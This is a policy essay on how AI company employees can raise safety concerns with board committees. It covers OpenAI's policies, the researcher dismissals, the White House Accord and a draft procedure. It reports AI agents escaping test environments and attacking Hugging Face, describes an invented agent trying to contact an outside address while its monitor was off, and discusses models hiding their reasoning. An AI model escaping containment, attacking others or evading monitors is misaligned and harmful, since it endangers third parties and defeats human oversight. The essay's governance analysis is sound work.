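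The 2024 policy barred staff from trying to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. The 2026 version has no equivalent ban. Instead, OpenAI promises to respect requests for anonymity and explains that it cannot use the line's metadata to identify reporters. These protections are useful, but a report could still reveal who wrote it if it contains details that only a few people knew.

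AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates the revised policy as the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. It finds that OpenAI wholly or partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI told the group it had started the revision before receiving them. It also finds no commitment to some of SB 53's requirements, including monthly updates to reporters, quarterly reports to directors and a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but employees can't tell from the policy.

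Even accounting complaints reach OpenAI's Audit Committee only if staff decide to notify it. This arrangement could satisfy Section 301 if the committee had adopted the procedure itself. OpenAI's website still carried the January version of the policy in July 2026, and it is unclear whether the company has revised it since.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and gave it a more independent role that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members: Zico Kolter, the chair and a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

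The committee oversees the safety and security processes for developing and releasing models. With the full board, it can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) restated this power in an update on its voluntary commitments. The company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests, so the committee gets its information mainly from the people whose decisions it might overrule.

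OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). The committee now belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), which has criticised OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements, considers this the most important of 20 concessions. According to LAist, the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett expected the committee to play a "pretty active role", with the right to control safety procedures and halt releases.

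Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), joined the committee on 9 September 2026, after the summer's incidents. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. With Christiano and Kolter as members, the committee should be able to understand a technical complaint without relying entirely on OpenAI's staff to explain it.

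Employees still have no published way to reach the committee. The Raising Concerns Policy gives no address for it and no right of appeal to it, and no other document OpenAI has published appears to provide either. In 2024 the company promised that the committee would meet regularly with representatives of its safety and security teams. A representative could raise a colleague's concern at such a meeting, but OpenAI did not explain who chooses the representatives or whether executives attend.

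### The emails about monitoring

In late September or early October 2026, the New York Times published a report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, which the Straits Times carried under the title *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. Two employees had warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

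The reporters had seen messages between the employees and executives, so there is good evidence that the warning was sent. The claim that OpenAI added no protections afterwards comes from the workers. According to the fuller text in DT Next, employees had raised similar concerns for months and said the company brushed those concerns aside or acted too slowly. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

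Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, answered that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development. In the reply the Times reported, he did not say what had happened to the two emails.

Twenty House Democrats followed this up on 29 October in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They complained that the company had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

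Better monitoring might well have helped. The California Department of Justice notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has since replayed the events through new monitoring systems, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, according to Constantin. The company ran that test itself and already knew what had happened, so the result may overstate how well the new systems work. Still, it suggests that the employees had identified an important weakness.

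A safety rule modelled on Section 301 would have applied to the emails, because the section covers complaints however they arrive. OpenAI would have needed a procedure for recording, keeping and dealing with warnings sent to an executive's inbox. SB 53 probably did not require such a procedure, because it requires developers to share with directors what employees submit through the anonymous channel, and these employees wrote to executives. Under OpenAI's own policy, managers should escalate concerns promptly, but a top executive could reasonably have thought that the concern had already reached the right level.

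If the procedure had sent the emails to independent directors, who had no release date to meet, they could have considered the executives' answer and hired an outside security firm to check the monitoring. Even a quarterly report could have reached them before the attack, which was still months away.

OpenAI's directors might still have agreed with the executives. They must disregard shareholders' financial interests when they consider safety, but a director could sincerely believe that fast testing serves the mission, for example because it reveals dangerous abilities sooner. Delaying a release would not have prevented this attack, because the agents escaped during testing. The directors would have had to demand better monitoring or stop the tests. Their responsibility for development gives them grounds to do so, but they would have needed to understand that the danger came before the release.

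The Times report does not show that either employee tried the Integrity Line. If they had, Compliance would have asked experts whether the right people were deciding with enough information. The executives had read the warning and given a reason for going ahead, so Compliance could have treated the matter as a business decision and told the employees that its review was over. It could also have taken the concern to the Safety and Security Committee, but the policy would not have required it to. An anonymous report might therefore have hidden the employees' names without changing who made the decision.

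### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that examined it. Both men had argued for preserving "monitorability", the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. They feared that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning out of sight.

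On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

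Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). Balesni had shared a proposal on monitorability with Greenblatt, and said he had permission to discuss it and had removed the company's secrets first. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and had opened a sensitive message by accident. All three deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

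OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they added that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, but did not specify it. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the firings, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

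The Raising Concerns Policy partly supports OpenAI's position on Signal. Its examples of misconduct include using unapproved communication channels and disclosing confidential information to third parties without permission. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement and legislators, but not conversations with an independent safety organisation such as METR. The researchers answer that nobody had investigated an incident like this before, that OpenAI was still writing the rules during the work, and that they followed the company's norms at the time. Outsiders have not seen the messages or the investigation file, so they cannot tell who is right.

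On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni posted a letter online, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, but they did not ask for their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access, to preserve monitorability, and to set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

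OpenAI's research leaders agreed with the recommendations, and the company shared their reply with the press. The Safety and Security Committee does not appear to have responded publicly. It may have looked into the matter privately, but as far as outsiders can see, the researchers wrote to directors and management replied, much as Enron's management handled Sherron Watkins's letter.

### What a Section 301 route could have done for the researchers

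Balesni had discussed his monitorability proposal with a board member and a senior executive before his dismissal, so lack of access to directors was not the researchers' main problem. An anonymous channel would have done little to protect people already known for their views, and neither the researchers' letter nor the press reports show that any of them tried the Integrity Line. They might also have hesitated to use the company's other reporting routes, because one of those listed in OpenAI's policy is its Global Security Investigations team, which questioned the three about the leak.

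Section 301's audit committee powers would have been more useful to them than its complaint channel. Independent directors with the same powers could have hired a law firm uninvolved in the dismissals to review the file. Several disputed points should be easy to check in OpenAI's records: whether Wang asked for her access to be removed, whether someone authorised Balesni to talk to Greenblatt, and which rules Korbak had received about METR. The directors could then have announced whether they stood by the dismissals without publishing trade secrets.

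Section 301 would not have obliged them to do this. It also gives directors no say over dismissals and would not have entitled the researchers to share company information with Greenblatt. Even where Section 806 or SB 53 protects a report, an employer can win by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. OpenAI's defence would therefore depend on the same disputed facts about sensitive information, whatever channel the researchers had used.

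Employees may also avoid a good channel if they think colleagues lost their jobs for speaking up. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid of raising safety concerns. He has a stake in the matter, and nobody has published figures on Integrity Line reports before and after October. But there is also an earlier case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former employee, claims that OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext because he took security concerns to the board, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If employees believe him, they may see reporting directly to the board as a risk instead of a protection. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to disclose whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

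In November, OpenAI acted on one of the researchers' requests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its safety work from inside the company. The assessors can see some unreleased models and talk to the staff responsible for them. Employees might also raise concerns with the assessors informally, but at least one agreement makes that difficult. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR story, reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. An engineer who is not on the list and wants to tell Apollo about a danger her managers have dismissed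 must still expect OpenAI to learn that she made contact.

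## A complaint procedure for the board committees promised in the White House Accord

OpenAI has a board committee on safety but no published way for employees to reach it, and other AI companies may end up in the same position. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). Each company promised an independent board committee to oversee its safety controls.

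### Four layers and a gap

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. Each has a close counterpart in the rules on company accounts.

| Layer in the Accord | Closest equivalent in accounting |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Internal control over financial reporting |
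| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Internal audit |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | The external auditor |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from the people who run and check the controls | The audit committee |
| None in the published terms | Complaint procedures |

Neither Mascellino nor the law firms that summarised the Accord mention any way for employees to complain. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said boards would independently review the auditors' reports. But a director who reads only official reports depends on the people who write them. WorldCom's audit committee also had official reports, but none from the property accountants who knew about the false entries.

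The Accord is about a page long. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

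Anthropic's board has a committee that seems to fit the fourth layer. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on Anthropic's stock market filing, describes a safety and risk committee with two members: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. It is unclear whether the Accord prompted Anthropic to create it. OpenAI already had its Safety and Security Committee, and in November it let in outside assessors. It is less clear what the other four signatories have done.

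On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI called the same day for common industry standards, so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster rivals. These are substantial steps, but executives announced them, and they do not help an employee who thinks the executives are wrong. No signatory appears to have published a complaint procedure for its committee since signing.

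### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company have been listed for years. OpenAI does not appear to have listed by early December, so it is the only signatory that Section 301 does not apply to, either directly or through a parent.

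According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors. This status exempts Anthropic from some board independence requirements, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on its nominating and governance committee. Anthropic must still comply with Rule 10A-3, which requires an independent audit committee with complaint procedures.

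Those procedures only have to cover accounting and auditing. An Anthropic accountant who suspects that the company booked a sale too early now has a legal right to report it anonymously through a channel set up by the audit committee, but a colleague who suspects that someone faked a safety test still has to rely on SB 53 and the company's own policy.

A safety concern can also qualify as an accounting complaint. Suppose a model damages a customer's systems and the company expects to pay for the damage. If executives hide the incident to keep the cost out of the accounts, an employee who reports this is making an accounting complaint, and Section 301 applies.

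More often, a safety concern will raise the question of whether the company has misled investors. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An employee with evidence that executives had released a model they privately thought unsafe might reasonably believe that Amodei's statement was misleading, and Section 806 could then protect a report about it. But general promises are hard to prove false. A precise statement, such as a claim that the company monitors every high-risk test, would give the employee a much better case.

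Staff opinions are harder to classify. After Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the probability above 10% within the decade. The State of AI, a news site, treated this as a disclosure problem because Anthropic was about to file a prospectus setting out its risks. Mowshowitz (2026) later judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing played the danger down "quite a lot". A company can disagree with its researchers about a probability without committing fraud, but it would be in more trouble if its executives shared Hubinger's estimate and told investors something else.

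The SEC has treated complaints unrelated to accounting as relevant to disclosure. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, partly because it had no system for passing employees' complaints of workplace misconduct to the staff who prepared its disclosures. A listed AI developer therefore has some reason to collect safety complaints centrally, even if Section 301 does not cover them.

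Disclosure law protects investors, though, and a company can often satisfy it by telling them about the danger. If an engineer reports that nobody is monitoring a test, the lawyers could solve the disclosure problem by adding a sentence to the next filing, and the test could continue unmonitored.

### Earlier proposals

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024, asked AI companies for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Its signatories were current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They accepted that staff should try such a process first if it was adequate, but wanted to be free to warn the public until one existed.

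The letter sensibly asked for more than one place to send complaints. Directors can stop a project but may side with the executives. Regulators are independent but may have no power over a danger that breaks no law. An outside safety organisation could understand a technical warning but could not order anyone to act on it. The letter did not name an organisation, and there is still no obvious candidate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that could start work by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They are planning it without government oversight, so an employee might not trust it with a complaint about one of them.

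Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, made a complementary proposal in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). He argued that each developer should have internal auditors who report to the board, test whether the developer's risk management works, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warned that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on its staff.

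The Accord's internal checking team resembles Schuett's proposal, but the published terms do not specify who appoints or can dismiss its head. At WorldCom, the audit committee had a say in any decision to dismiss Cynthia Cooper. A checking team would find it much harder to expose the head of research if it answered only to that person.

### A draft procedure

A board safety committee could adopt a procedure like the one below, which is an illustration and not any company's policy. It borrows from Section 301, SB 53 and the companies' existing channels.

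> 1. Any current or former employee, contractor or outside evaluator may report a good-faith concern that the company's models, or how it trains, tests, secures or releases them, could cause serious harm. They may also report that the company has broken a safety law or its own safety policy.

This is about as broad as OpenAI's current policy, and it lets an engineer challenge a risk that executives have knowingly accepted.

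> 2. A manager who rejects a written safety concern, or leaves it unresolved for five working days, must enter it in the complaint log.

The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring wrote to executives rather than to a hotline. Directors do not need to see every technical disagreement, but they should be able to see concerns that management has rejected. Some managers will fail to log these concerns, so employees can also submit them themselves.

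> 3. An outside vendor receives reports and immediately sends each one, unedited, to the committee's chair and its complaints officer. The officer triages them. The committee appoints the officer and sets the officer's pay, and only the committee can dismiss the officer.

The complaints officer would fit best in an internal audit department like the one Schuett proposed. The team that checks the safety controls would be a poor choice, since many complaints will allege that it missed something. The officer can pass a dispute about pay to human resources, but the chair has the original complaint and can object if it was really about safety. Unless the complaint is about the responsible executive, the officer should also tell that executive about a technical danger early, without naming the reporter.

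> 4. Committee members must pass the independence test for audit committees, take their board pay in cash, and hold no shares or options in the company. A member who approved a decision may not review it.

Rule 10A-3 bans side payments to audit committee members but lets them own shares. Shareholders have good reason to want honest accounts, but they may also have good reason to oppose delaying a profitable model. If everyone on the committee approved the decision that a complaint is about, the complaint needs to go to another body. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be the natural choice.

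> 5. The committee retains at least two outside technical advisers before any complaint arrives. The company gives them whatever access to models, code and records the committee requests.

> 6. The company pays the costs that the committee determines, including computing time to repeat a test.

Section 301 supplies most of this, since it already lets audit committees hire advisers at the company's expense. Computing time would have to be added, because repeating a safety test may take scarce chips that the executives control, whereas an accountant can re-examine an invoice at almost no cost.

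> 7. Within one day of receiving a report, the officer acknowledges it and decides whether serious harm could occur before the committee's next meeting. If so, at least two members meet within 48 hours. The committee makes a first finding on all other safety reports within 30 days.

> 8. The chair may pause a specified test, training run or release for up to 72 hours, and the committee may extend the pause. Only the full board may overrule them, by a recorded vote with written reasons.

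Section 301 lets an audit committee investigate a suspicious transaction but does not let it stop one. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that OpenAI's committee can already halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus to leave such decisions to the board.

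The pause has to cover tests and training as well as releases, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing. Seventy-two hours is short compared with the delays the companies have recently imposed on themselves. A longer pause would need the agreement of more directors.

> 9. The reporter can exchange anonymous messages with the officer, receives an update at least once a month, and learns the outcome and the reasons for it. Nobody may try to identify an anonymous reporter. If the company wants to dismiss a known reporter within a year of the report, a law firm chosen by the committee must review the case first.

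> 10. Reporters may also take the same concern to a regulator, or to an independent safety organisation that the committee has approved.

The monthly updates come from SB 53. A review before dismissal would give directors an independent account of the evidence, which outsiders still lack in the case of OpenAI's three researchers. A company could still fire someone who had leaked secrets. Approving a safety organisation in advance would also settle what employees may tell it, which OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about.

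> 11. The vendor and the company each keep every report, the evidence and the decision for seven years. Once a year the company publishes how many safety reports it received, how many the committee examined and how many led to a change.

Two sets of records make it harder to lose a complaint. The published figures would need as much caution as any other hotline count.

### A monitor switched off

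Aldwick, an invented AI developer, is testing whether a new model can break into computer systems. A second model monitors the test and raises an alarm if an agent tries to reach anything outside the test environment. Nearly all the alarms have been false, and each one stops the test. On Friday the head of evaluations has the monitor switched off. Several people question this at Monday's team meeting, and he answers that the environment has no internet connection. Eight days of testing remain, and Aldwick cannot release the model without the results.

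On Tuesday morning, Day 1, an engineer who had kept quiet at the meeting files an anonymous report that includes the time of the change. The vendor sends it to the committee's chair and the complaints officer. The officer treats it as urgent because the test is still running, and asks the engineer through the vendor's mailbox how many people know. She says about ten. The officer therefore requests the settings for every test under way that week, as an ordinary internal audit might, so the request does not reveal that anyone has complained.

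The records confirm her account by mid-afternoon. The chair telephones one of the committee's advisers, who thinks the environment is probably sealed but points out that nobody would notice if it weren't. At four o'clock the chair pauses the test. Staff save the records before they stop the agents, and Aldwick's other work continues.

On day 2 the committee meets by video. The head of evaluations argues, reasonably, that the false alarms were ruining the results, the network is closed, and every lost day delays the release. The adviser replies that the monitor is there in case the closed network turns out to have a hole. The committee decides that the test may resume only with a working monitor, and asks for a search of the network records since Friday.

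The search finishes on day 3 and finds that an agent tried 19 times over the weekend to contact an outside address. The network blocked every attempt. The head of evaluations and the engineer were both right, he about the network and the engineer in worrying that nobody was watching. Meanwhile, the evaluations team has adjusted the monitor to raise fewer false alarms. The test restarts on the morning of day 4, less than three days after the chair stopped it.

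By day 10 the committee's lawyers have found that Aldwick promised in its published safety framework to monitor all high-risk tests. Switching off the monitoring probably violated the framework, which makes this a legal matter under SB 53. Aldwick is a listed company and repeated the promise in its annual report, so the chair also sends the papers to the audit committee. On day 30 the safety committee finds that the head of evaluations acted openly and in good faith but had no authority to drop a published safeguard. It requires a second person, from outside his team, to approve any such change in future. The engineer reads the finding in the mailbox. Nobody at Aldwick knows who she is, though some colleagues suspect she is one of the people who spoke up on Monday.

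Under SB 53's quarterly minimum, the directors might not have seen her report until long after the test had finished.

### Objections

Aldwick's case is easy in one respect, because the monitor was either on or off. Accountants have detailed rules and a working idea of what is material, while AI developers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is or how much danger is acceptable. This difference is serious, but it affects some complaints much more than others. A committee can establish whether staff skipped a test, edited a result or disabled a safeguard by comparing the facts with the company's own policy. If an engineer accepts all the facts but thinks the risk is too high, the committee has to use its judgement, and it should at least have to write down its reasons. Accounting rules did not remove the need for judgement either, as Andersen's approval of the Raptors showed.

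Common standards would help, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop them. However, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A shared rule on how to handle complaints looks much less risky than one on when to pause.

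Many directors would also struggle to understand a technical complaint. OpenAI's committee includes two machine learning experts, but neither member of Anthropic's committee made his career in the field. Max Bobbitt relied on Cooper's team and KPMG at WorldCom, and a safety committee could rely on its complaints officer and advisers in the same way. Independent advisers would be hard to find, since many people who understand frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one or hold its shares. Using two advisers with different backgrounds would reduce this problem but not solve it.

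Speed is a harder problem. A quarterly meeting is too slow for a model that is about to be released, and no complaint procedure, even one with a 48-hour deadline, can deal with an agent that is already attacking another company. The engineers running a test need the authority to stop it immediately, without asking a director. Complaints are useful for weaknesses that people notice in advance, as the two OpenAI employees did.

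Anonymity may not work in a small team. If only three people knew that a test result had changed, an unsigned report about it gives its author little protection. The officer can sometimes disguise the inquiry as a routine check, as at Aldwick, and accepting reports from the whole company increases the number of people who could have sent each one. Neither method helps staff whose views are already well known. They need protection against dismissal, which an internal policy provides less reliably than a law.

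Companies already use triage to handle large numbers of hotline reports, and the committee could do the same if a broad procedure brought in more complaints than it could read. AI developers employ many people with strong opinions about safety, and a few might file report after report in the hope of slowing the company down. But the draft separates the right to report from the power to pause, so even a thousand reports would not stop a training run unless the chair found one of them convincing. The greater danger is that staff shorten the reports to a line or two each, as Wells Fargo did, and the directors stop noticing them.

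A committee can follow the whole procedure and still side with management because its members want the company to succeed. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that many directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the nonprofit's board, and Paul Christiano has no vote on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, but the founders helped select the first trustees, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

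Even directors willing to confront management may lack the practical power to win. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that a legal right can be of little use when staff and investors oppose its use. It does not show what happens when a board stops a dangerous project, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, had caused the dismissal. A three-day pause of one test is much easier to defend than the removal of a chief executive, so there is good reason to give the committee a small power that it might use. If the directors simply side with management, the employee's remaining protection is the right to go to someone outside.

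Finally, nobody can delist a company for breaking the Accord. That matters less than it seems, because exchanges are reluctant to delist companies that are trying to comply with Section 301. A large developer could also give its procedure some legal force by including it in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. The Federal Trade Commission is already investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it might also investigate a company that advertised a complaint channel and then ignored it. Both forms of enforcement depend on the company choosing to publish its procedure. A cautious lawyer could advise against publishing because of the legal exposure, and only legislation would remove the choice. Crowell & Moring report that the signatories went no further than suggesting that it may make sense to turn the Accord into law "over time".

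### What an outside auditor could check

The Accord's external auditor or evaluator would assess controls, monitoring and detection. A complaint procedure could reasonably count as detection, but the published terms do not mention it, so the committee should include it in the auditor's contract.

Much of the work would resemble an accounting auditor's tests of a hotline, but some checks would be easier. At Aldwick, computer records would show to the minute when the monitor went off, when the chair ordered the pause and when the agents stopped. If the agents had kept running until Wednesday, the auditor would know that the committee had formal authority to pause them but could not do so in practice.

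The auditor would have more trouble judging how serious a failure was, because no dollar threshold applies to a lost warning about a dangerous model. The auditor could instead classify a failure by what the missing complaint could have stopped. Losing a report about an unmonitored cyber test would then be a major failure even if nothing had escaped. The auditor should also survey staff anonymously, because a log cannot contain concerns that people were afraid to report.

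None of this would show that the directors had made the right decision. An auditor could confirm that the committee heard the engineer, took advice and recorded its reasons, and still think it had let a dangerous test continue. The Accord leaves room for an evaluator with technical knowledge to raise that disagreement with the committee, but the committee would not have to agree.

Illinois could make such checks compulsory. Its SB 315 requires safety audits of frontier developers from 2028, and it is the only law in Crowell & Moring's survey of the new state laws that requires them. How much an audit reveals about complaints will probably depend on whether the developer's safety framework describes a complaint procedure, because an auditor who tests a company against its own framework has much less reason to look for a procedure that the framework leaves out. California's new process for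 validating AI auditors may help establish who is competent to do the work. By passing the FRONTIER Act, Congress could still displace the Illinois audits before they begin.
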